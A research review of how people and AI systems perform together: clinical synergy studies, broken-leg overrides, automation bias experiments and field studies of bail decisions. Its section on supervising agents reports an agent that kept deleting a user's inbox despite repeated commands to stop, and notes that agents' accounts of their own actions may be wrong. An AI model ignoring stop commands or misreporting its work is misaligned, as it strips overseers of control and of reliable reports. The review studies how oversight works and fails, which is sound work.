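| Study | Person | AI | Final | Rescues (101) | Correct advice rejected (010) | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 | 238 | No |
| ECG | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 | 102 | No |
| Spinal X-ray | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 | 9 | Yes |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 | 649 | No |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 | 350 | No |
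| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 | 345 | Yes |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 | 251 | Yes |

Synergy appeared only where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, though only slightly so in the X-ray study. Where the AI was more accurate, clinicians always rejected its correct advice more often than they corrected its mistakes. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it and the team loses the only thing the person could have added.

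The counts don't really support that explanation. In the four studies without synergy, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85 to 91 percent of the time. Clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right accepted the correction only 16 to 41 percent of the time. These teams fell short because clinicians ignored good advice, and there is little sign that they deferred to bad advice. The endoscopists in the colorectal study gave up right answers far more often, in 36 percent of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted them, but they also accepted 77 percent of its valid corrections.

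Part of the trap is arithmetic and holds whatever people's attitudes are. A better AI makes fewer errors for people to correct and gives more correct advice that they might reject. In the ECG study, only the professional was right at first in 83 cases, and only the AI was right in 173. Even if the professionals had kept all 83 right answers, they would have had to accept the AI's answer in more than half of the 173 cases to beat it.

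The design of the studies may also have encouraged stubbornness, since everyone had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. In a hospital that shows the AI's answer first, clinicians might defer to it, as the name "dominance trap" suggests. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. The two that used a real one showed the largest gains, though the X-ray study had only seven orthopaedists and twelve images. The final decision was also always a second look at the case. In the colitis study, more than half of the improvement over the unaided clinicians came from cases in which the clinician's first answer matched the AI's and the clinician then changed it. Clinicians may have made some of those changes on a second look even without the AI.

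The condition only rearranges the definition of synergy, so it must hold whenever each case has two possible answers, someone eventually learns the right one, and all errors are equally bad. It shows where a gain or loss arises, but it doesn't predict either. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that synergy is known only afterwards, so it can't help a doctor decide whether to trust the AI about the next patient. Synergy is also relative, since a poor doctor and a poor program can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, even if the result is still poor. It also ignores the extra resources the pair may need. A gain of one percentage point may not justify doubling the time that each diagnosis takes.

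### Broken legs

In his 1954 book, Meehl described the best reason for a person to overrule a more accurate algorithm. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will expect him to stay at home. A *broken-leg case* is one in which the person knows a decisive fact that the algorithm does not take into account.

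The person needs information that the algorithm lacks, because with the same information people can almost never beat a good statistical rule. Recht (2025) explains why in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. If 80 percent of the applicants with a certain income, job and payment record have repaid their loans, then predicting "will repay" for all such applicants is right about 80 percent of the time. An officer who sees only those facts can't tell which applicants are the exceptions, and so can do better only by luck. Recht concludes that statistical rules win almost by definition once people agree to judge predictions by their average success. His argument requires that the future resemble the past and that there be enough past cases to count, so it fails for a new kind of loan or a very rare disease.

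Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice things that no table includes, but he still wanted to count the results. Once the clinician has made a definite guess, Meehl wrote, "we can check up on him actuarially."

People who look for exceptions like the broken leg tend to find too many, and the example of the professor suggests why. Suppose that over several years he is laid up with a broken leg on 10 Fridays and looks tired on another 50. Tiredness lowers his chance of going to the cinema from 90 to 70 percent, so he still goes on about 35 of those 50 Fridays. An observer who overrides the table's prediction that he will go on all 60 Fridays corrects 10 errors when he is laid up and about 15 when he is tired, but introduces about 35 new ones. That is a net loss of about 10 correct predictions, whereas overriding only for the broken leg gains 10.

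The mistake is to treat a relevant fact as decisive. Every loan applicant has something unusual about them, and much of it does bear on whether they will repay. But if the program gives an applicant a 90 percent chance of repaying, a new fact justifies an override only if it lowers that chance below 50 percent (assuming that both kinds of error are equally costly). Few facts lower it that much, and the better the program, the fewer there are, because its predictions are more confident and better founded.

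The four clinical studies without synergy fit this pattern, since the clinicians who stood by their own answer against the AI were wrong more often than right. But these studies are not a fair test of broken-leg cases, because the clinicians seem to have worked mainly from the same images and traces as the AI and so had few outside facts to contribute. A doctor who has talked to the patient has more, though that advantage may shrink. Recht notes that hospitals now keep detailed electronic records, which language models can process. Once a broken leg is in the record and the program takes it into account, knowing about it no longer gives the doctor an advantage.

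### When synergy is out of reach

If one partner is better at everything, no amount of skill in combining them will help. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove this and related results with a simple model. They sort cases into types, and the person and the algorithm each have an average error on each type. They assume that the team's error on a given type always lies somewhere between the two. If the person's error is h, the algorithm's is a, and the team gives the person a weight w between 0 and 1, then

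team's error = w × h + (1 − w) × a

The pair can beat both its members only if each is better on some types of case and the pair gives more weight to whichever is better on the type at hand. If the algorithm is at least as good as the person on every type, giving the person any weight leaves the error the same or makes it worse. The same is true in reverse if the person is at least as good on every type. The pair also can't beat both members if the weight never changes. For example, an officer who follows the program on a random half of all files ends up with an error halfway between the two averages, which can't be below the smaller one.

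Donahue and colleagues give the example of doctors who grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. On average, the doctors alone are off by 0.75 grades and the algorithm alone by 0.5. The patients fall into two equally common types.

| | Type of patient | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on doctor | Team's error | Team's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | A | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
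| | B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.64 | |
| Scenario 2 | A | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| | B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 | |
| Scenario 3 | A | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| | B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 | |

In scenario 1, the doctors trust themselves on the patients they are worse at, and the team does worse than either partner alone. In scenario 2, the doctors tend to trust themselves on the patients they are better at, but the team still does slightly worse than the algorithm alone. In scenario 3, they do this to exactly the same degree, and the team beats both partners only because the strengths of doctor and algorithm differ more.

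When the algorithm is better on average, the general condition is

(H − A) × average of w < Cov(w, a − h)

where H and A are the average errors of the person and the algorithm. The covariance on the right measures how strongly the weight on the person rises in cases where the algorithm does relatively badly. The left side is the price of involving a partner who is worse on average. In scenarios 2 and 3 that price is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The covariance is 0.10 in scenario 2, which is too little, and 0.175 in scenario 3, which is enough.

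In the same model, the team can do better than the unaided doctor on every type of patient only if the algorithm is better on every type, and then synergy is impossible. So wherever there is synergy, at least one group gains nothing compared with the doctor alone. In scenario 3, the doctor's error for type B patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46 once the algorithm is involved. This raises a fairness problem if the types match race or sex, because a hospital could improve its average accuracy while making diagnosis worse for one group.

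The assumption most likely to fail is that the team's error lies between those of its members. If a doctor's grade for a patient is 2, the algorithm's is 4 and the true grade is 3, their average is exactly right. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so even a fixed average of two estimates can beat both. The impossibility results therefore apply better to decisions where someone picks one answer or the other than to numerical estimates.

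Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, reaches a similar division with a much stricter standard, which requires a human-AI team to beat an imaginary judge who picks the better of the two answers in every case. A team that only chooses between the answers can at best tie with that judge, but for numerical estimates a weighted average can sometimes do better. The colorectal team fails this test because it was right 80 percent of the time, and always choosing the better answer would have raised that to 87 percent. No such judge exists in practice, so the usual comparison with the better partner is more useful for deciding whom to employ, but Ferrario's standard shows how much a team could gain by always using the better answer.

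### Why confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that settling disagreements by following the more confident partner can't be guaranteed to work, even when both partners judge their own reliability perfectly. They assume that each partner gives a *calibrated* probability, meaning that if an officer gives a group of applicants a 95 percent chance of repaying, 95 percent of them do repay. A fixed rule, such as averaging the two probabilities or following the more confident partner, then turns them into a yes or a no.

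Peng and colleagues require only that the rule never do worse than the *less* accurate partner. Yet only rules that essentially always follow the same partner meet this standard in every possible situation.

However, calibration describes all of an officer's cases, and the team needs to know how reliable the officer's confidence is in the cases where the partners disagree. Suppose an officer gives each of 100 applicants a 95 percent chance of repaying, and 95 of them repay, so the officer is perfectly calibrated. If the program recommends refusing only the five who later default, the officer is wrong every time the two disagree, despite being 95 percent sure.

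The one exception is when a calibrated partner is completely certain. The other's opinion then can't change anything, and it is always safe to follow the certain partner. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest letting one partner make the decisions while the other steps in only to stop obvious mistakes. A real broken leg would qualify, or come very close, but a tired professor would not.

The theorem shows that a rule of this kind must fail in some situations, but not how often, and a bank may never meet the situations in which its own rule fails. It also assumes that the rule uses only the two probabilities, whereas an officer can look at the file. A bank can avoid these failures if it has information about both partners together. For example, it can learn from records of past disagreements and their outcomes who tends to be right in which kind of case. Independence also helps, because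 two partners who err for unrelated reasons seldom make the same mistake. But a bank can't assume independence when the officer and the program use the same application.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to calculate the highest correlation between the two partners' errors at which a rule based on their answers and confidence can still make the pair beat both its members. For equally accurate partners, they put this limit at roughly the partners' accuracy. Partners who fail on the same cases do have less to offer each other. But the formula is exact only when both do little better than guessing, so it is a poor guide for the paper's own example of radiologists with 75 percent accuracy.

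### Good enough to help, good enough to replace

Combining independent evidence can achieve more than choosing between two answers. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5 percent. If both flag it for independent reasons, the chance is 83 percent. If 6.5 percent is too low to justify treatment but 83 percent is high enough, the pair can correctly treat a sick patient whom each member alone would wrongly have left untreated.

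But the reasons are seldom independent. An officer sees a low income in the file and then a low score from the program, and takes the score as a second reason to refuse. If the program gave a low score mainly because of the income, the officer has counted the same fact twice. Economists call this *correlation neglect*. Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of a person who makes only this mistake.

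In the model, the person and the AI both estimate an unknown quantity, and the error is the average squared distance from the truth. Each draws on a pool of clues, and the more clues they have, the stronger their information. Let τ₀ be the strength of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H the strength of the person's information and τ_A the strength of the AI's. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The errors are then

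person alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

team = 1 / T + 2λτ_A / T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first part of the team's error is the error it would have if its two members were independent, and the second is the error their overlap adds.

The team beats the person alone only when τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). If the overlap λ is below one half, this threshold is negative and even a weak AI helps. If λ is above one half, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because it adds little and the person overrates what it adds. When τ_A exceeds a second threshold, the team does worse than the AI alone. The team therefore beats both its members when τ_A is between the two thresholds. The table gives both thresholds for the case where the person's information and the prior knowledge each have a strength of 1.

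| Share of the AI's clues that the person already has | AI helps the person once its strength exceeds | AI alone is best once its strength exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The pair beats both its members only when the AI is good enough to help the person but not good enough to replace them. This range of AI ability narrows as the person's information and the AI's overlap more, and it is gone by an overlap of 75 percent. At that overlap or above, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves.

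Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way, automation will eventually be the best choice in every field. This conclusion depends entirely on people double counting facts the AI has already used. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would always add something to the AI, however strong it became, so automation would never be the best choice. Training officers to recognise which facts the program has already used would therefore extend the range in which they are useful. So would building programs to predict what officers miss, which Amin and colleagues recommend to designers.

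The person in the model is also unusual in knowing exactly how accurate the AI is and in giving its advice the full weight it would deserve if it were independent. The clinicians in the four studies without synergy, by contrast, rejected most of the AI's valid corrections. A model of people who underrate advice would have different thresholds.

The model also treats the overlap as fixed within each field. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that a better AI draws more clues at random from the same pool, so the share that the human already has stays constant. But a hospital that lets its AI listen to consultations changes the pool by giving the AI clues that only the doctor used to have, which makes the AI stronger and also raises the overlap. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future research, so a hospital can't yet look up its own position in the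 table.

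## Can people tell when the algorithm is wrong?

A person with the final say improves on an algorithm only by catching some of its errors while leaving most of its correct answers alone. Engineers and psychologists studied how well people do this in factories and cockpits long before hospitals and banks had AI, and many of their findings were discouraging.

### The ironies of automation

In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants and aircraft that a computer controls while a human operator watches, ready to take over. Designers automate such systems partly because they think operators are unreliable. Yet they leave the operator every task they can't work out how to automate, often including dealing with emergencies. As a result, a more advanced system may depend more on its operator.

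Anyone who supervises a machine faces four difficulties. Bainbridge described three and briefly mentioned the fourth, which later researchers have studied more closely.

Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task". The operator lacks the *capacity* to check each step, because the computer decides faster and takes more into account. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why anyone should believe the operator when the two disagree.

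Even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when it stops working.

People get worse at what they no longer practise, so an operator who has only watched the algorithm for years may do the job badly when they have to take over.

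The problem of *attitude* is that people stop checking a machine that has worked well for a long time. Researchers call this complacency, and it often occurs together with automation bias. Limited capacity makes both worse, since an officer who can't follow how a program reached its answer has more reason to trust the answer.

### Why a good system is harder to supervise than a poor one

A sensible person would check a reliable program less, so complacency is not necessarily laziness. Suppose a loan officer spends ten minutes checking each of a program's answers, catches 80 percent of its errors, and wrongly objects to 5 percent of its correct answers.

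| In 1,000 files | Program wrong in 1 file in 4 | Program wrong in 1 file in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the program | 250 | 5 |
| Errors the officer catches | 200 | 4 |
| Correct answers she objects to | 38 | 50 |
| Share of her objections that are right | 84% | 7% |
| Checking time per error caught | 50 minutes | 42 hours |

With the better program, she works for about a week to catch one error, and 50 of her 54 objections are mistaken. If she learns from this, she will check less, doubt herself more, and miss the four errors she could have caught. With the worse program, she catches errors every hour, so she has good reason to stay alert.

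Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have increasingly and rather reluctantly accepted that a tool for high-stakes decisions should therefore be clearly better than a human expert. It then matters little if the supervisor stops paying attention. Visibly fallible tools are an exception, because people who know that a tool is often wrong keep thinking for themselves. Such a tool can still be worth having if it draws on information that the person lacks. The dangerous tools are those in between, which people trust more than their accuracy justifies.

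People may see that a tool is fallible because it has a reputation for error or because its individual errors are easy to spot. Bainbridge asked for easily spotted errors when she wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She noted that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Experiments with doctors suggest that people can work with even a very bad AI without realising that it is bad.

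### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when a good system starts to malfunction. The 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but had edited the recommendations so that 90 percent were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction.

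Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. At the start, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the later blocks they did better than the AI, so they must have rejected some of its bad advice, but they did worse than people working unaided. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5 percent) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5 percent) said they had noticed this.

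Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, or making people reason about a case before they accept an answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but it didn't. In the last block, participants who had judged first scored 52 percent, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the gap could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that judging first made no difference.

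In the last block, there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so it disagreed with participants who had judged first only when they were right. They still gave up enough right answers to fall below their own unaided score. Over the session, they became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were no less accurate, and this confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led them to question their own judgement rather than the AI's.

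The study has several limits. Over a third of the participants (18) were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors, though experience made no detectable difference. Participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could explain some of the decline, though the steady unaided scores count against this. Each block had ten recordings, so the fall from 90 to 60 percent meant three extra errors, which are hard to notice without being sure of the right answers. The fall to zero should have been easier to spot, but the researchers changed the traces at the same time, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. Malfunctions in a hospital may well be subtler than this one, and doctors there may well be busier.

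The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did even worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent, so expertise gave only partial protection. This AI was also simulated, and its error rate of 30 percent in the later cases was high, so the figures measure how people respond to bad advice, not how often a real product would mislead them.

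Earlier research had made cognitive forcing look more promising. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. It cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to consider why the AI might be mistaken. Stricter forms improved decisions more, but people found them less pleasant to use. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering first gave doctors no advantage.

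These findings may be compatible. A doctor who forms an opinion first can compare it with the AI's answer, but the comparison doesn't show which one is right. Buçinca's participants had to look for a flaw in the advice, whereas Schlicker's only had to commit to an answer of their own, and had no new information to help them decide when the AI disagreed.

### Missing an error and letting it stand

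People sometimes fail to correct an algorithm because they have no way to tell that it is wrong. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants had nine facts about each pupil, such as family background and favourite subject, and could choose a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers matched the two recommendations so that they almost never differed by more than two percentiles, and told participants that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

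Being able to adjust the recommendation they received made participants more willing to use the algorithm. Those who had to accept the recommendation chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time, and those who could adjust it chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often. Participants who could make adjustments were also more confident in the resulting predictions, but those predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4 when nobody could make changes.

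The participants changed 63 percent of the recommendations, so they weren't simply approving whatever they saw. But they adjusted the worst recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles off, less often than the others (60 percent of the time compared with 64 percent) and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake".

That may be too hard on the monitors. The model had already made the best use it could of nine facts, so the pupils it got badly wrong were those whose results were surprising given those facts. The participants had only the same nine facts, so they had no extra evidence that could reveal the model's errors. The experiment therefore shows little about how well a doctor or loan officer with other evidence would do.

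The loss of 0.6 percentiles is small, and a bank might accept it if keeping a person involved persuaded its staff to use a better tool. In the experiment, greater use of the algorithm brought no benefit because the human recommendations were just as good. If the uptake figures stayed the same, the algorithm would have to beat the human alternative by nearly 9 percentiles, about half of the algorithm's average error, for the extra 7 percent of decisions to make up for the loss.

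In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) sent 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct, so it was easy to see that the pupil deserved 8 in one version of the exercise and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had, then asked every teacher what mark the exercise deserved.

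| Mark already given | Distance from the right mark, "colleague" | Distance from the right mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.30 marks, or 22 percent, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The label made no clear difference to how much teachers corrected lenient marks.

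However, the teachers left a large part of the error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it, so most of the failure had nothing to do with AI. The teachers could already see a mark, and people tend to stay near a number they have just seen, which psychologists call *anchoring*. The AI label made this somewhat worse in one direction. This matters most for decisions such as loans and bail, where an overly harsh recommendation affects someone who isn't present.

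Goulas and colleagues think that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because strictness made the AI seem competent and responsible. This explanation is the weakest part of the study, because they asked about these impressions only after the teachers had given their marks, and the teachers rated human graders as more able than AI whether the mark was harsh or lenient. The effect also appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or were confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain. No real pupil's mark depended on the teachers' answers. Still, the study shows that an employer can't assume staff will correct an error just because they have the information they need to spot it.

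### When results contradict the algorithm

Sele and Chugunova's participants never learned the right answers during the task, and people might supervise an algorithm better if they could see how its advice turned out. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, let physicians see these outcomes in two online experiments with 105 and 118 participants. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

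The classification was meaningless in both experiments. In the first, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Patients treated, "high" | Patients treated, "low" | Rated effectiveness, "high" | Rated effectiveness, "low" | Correct rating |
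|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | 89% | 56% | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing | 78% | 37% | 68 | 47 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, following them would have denied a useful drug to people who needed it. In the second, the physicians also came to believe that a useless drug worked.

People who followed the AI limited the evidence they could collect against it. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fare without the drug. Similarly, a bank can't see whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid their loans. But limited evidence doesn't fully excuse the physicians in the second experiment, who left about 25 of the 60 patients untreated and could have seen that these patients recovered as often as the treated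 ones.

Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been sensibly cautious. Most doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing about the disease or whether anyone had validated the AI. A real classification might draw on thousands of patients, and 60 cases would be a poor reason to abandon it. This is a fair defence of how they treated the patients, but it is less convincing for their ratings, because they had just watched the drug fail when they were asked at the end how well it had worked.

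Warnings help somewhat. In three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified images of tissue with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. In the first, with 175 university students, one group read that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time and another read that it was right 80 percent of the time. These statements are equivalent, but the students who read about errors followed the bad advice less. They also picked up less of the AI's bias, as measured when they classified further images without it. A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced how much of the bias people picked up.

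In the third experiment, people who received the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. The task was to judge which of two colours was more common in an image. This was easy to do unaided, so the AI's advice was more likely to cause errors than prevent them. A warning would probably be more useful with a tool that provides information its user doesn't have.

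### Supervising agents

An *AI agent* carries out a task in many steps, such as writing and testing a program, and uses other software along the way. Its supervisor has to judge a series of actions, some of which take effect before anyone has looked at them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies agent failures, describes two cases that call for different remedies. In one, an agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check that let in the people it should have kept out, and the fault reached more than 170 apps unnoticed. In the other, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the contents of a Gmail inbox. The user noticed at once, but the agent carried on despite repeated commands to stop. Closer attention might have caught the first failure, but it couldn't have prevented the second.

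Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents worsen all the difficulties Bainbridge described. The user has to pursue a goal while also checking that the agent is acting safely. An agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them, and its account of what it did may be wrong. It also keeps asking for permission, and people who approve request after request stop reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". They add that, over months, users lose the knowledge and critical habits they would need to object.

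Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as evidence that an agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make later users less careful. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't show that it has happened. Its claim that AI use weakens people's critical abilities rests partly on users' own reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing, which is weak support for the slogan "oversight degrades the overseer". There is better evidence for its account of what goes wrong within a single session.

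In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its tests, and sometimes code with a defect that the tests missed. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the failure was visible, but they often missed the other defects, often while highly confident. Many used general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it. This supports the idea that people can supervise a system whose individual errors are easy to see. In earlier interviews, one user said that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it".

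The obvious response is to show people more clearly what the agent has done. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this in three small studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. In the first, participants used the existing display, a long record of steps and screenshots. When they asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, they ended up with a wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts. One participant, who had asked for a pizza, read in the record that the agent had put three items in the shopping basket and believed it, though the basket held only two.

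For the last study, the researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who used the old display. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but it gives little reason to expect that a clearer record will be enough.

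Mitchell and colleagues agree that better displays are only part of the solution. They propose six groups of measures, some for developers and some for employers.

| Measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Users record their own view first; the agent stops for an explicit check before a consequential step |
| Fewer, better approvals | The agent handles routine steps alone and presents related changes together; software checks whatever needs no judgement |
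| Monitoring of reviewers | The employer plants known errors, or looks for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant |
| Training | Staff regularly do the work without AI and learn which errors to expect |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts |
| Choice of reviewer | Reviewers know the subject, don't gain from approval and have no targets that reward speed |

They take most of these from research on other kinds of automation, and a few are new and untested. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on human oversight still concerns conventional AI. The evidence for deliberate friction is mixed, as Schlicker's heart-sound study shows. Breaks make sense because attention fades quickly, but that finding comes from people watching displays, not reviewing code. Automatic checks expose some errors, but Dissanayake's silent defects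 were dangerous because they had passed the checks. An employer who adds such checks should expect reviewers to look less closely at whatever passes them.

Planted errors can show whether a reviewer is still paying attention, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Her warning applies less to a few planted errors that someone removes before they do harm, provided staff know about them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use the results to judge their staff, who would then work to look attentive, which would defeat the purpose of the measurement.

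They reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the harder task. They argue more convincingly that training on users' preferences won't make supervision unnecessary, because users often prefer fluent, agreeable answers, and so their approval is a poor measure of whether anyone has checked the work.

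Schlicker and colleagues would give part of the job of spotting errors to people who see many cases at once. A doctor who hears ten heart recordings has to notice that the AI has made four errors instead of one. A hospital that collects a thousand would see 400 errors instead of 100, a difference too large to be chance. The hospital would need the correct diagnoses to count errors, but even without them it could notice that the AI had suddenly begun to call far more hearts abnormal than it did the month before.

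## What happens when judges and caseworkers overrule an algorithm?

When a court jails a defendant before trial, it never learns whether he would have turned up if released. Most records of real decisions have a similar gap, though a hospital counting an AI's errors can usually find out eventually what was wrong with each patient. Field studies of people overruling algorithms differ mainly in how they get around the missing outcomes.

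### The selective labels problem

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether a program could improve on its loan officers. If an officer had approved a loan that the program would have refused, the company could check whether the borrower repaid it. But there was no repayment record to check when an officer had refused a loan that the program would have approved. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because the human decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or "label".

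In American courts, the problem arises with bail. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial and on what conditions, such as a cash deposit. Many courts give the judge a *risk score*, which uses facts such as age and past convictions to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit a crime before the trial, though only defendants who are released can do either.

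Researchers can't simply fill the gap with the records of similar people who went free, because the judge may have seen differences that the records don't show. For example, a judge might see 100 defendants of the same age with the same criminal record, and release 60 and jail 40 because of how they behave in the courtroom. Suppose 9 of the 60, or 15 percent, miss their trial. If the judge read the defendants' behaviour well, the other 40 would have missed trial at a higher rate had they been released. If the behaviour meant nothing, their rate would have been about the same. A study of human judgement has to measure that difference, so it can't assume there is none.

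### An algorithm against New York's judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got around the problem using bail cases heard in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released many more than others. The lenient judges' records therefore include defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed, and show how they behaved after release.

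Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. The 10 people the algorithm rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90 are treated as jailed, which leaves 80 whose behaviour after release is on record. If fewer of them miss court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge while jailing the same number.

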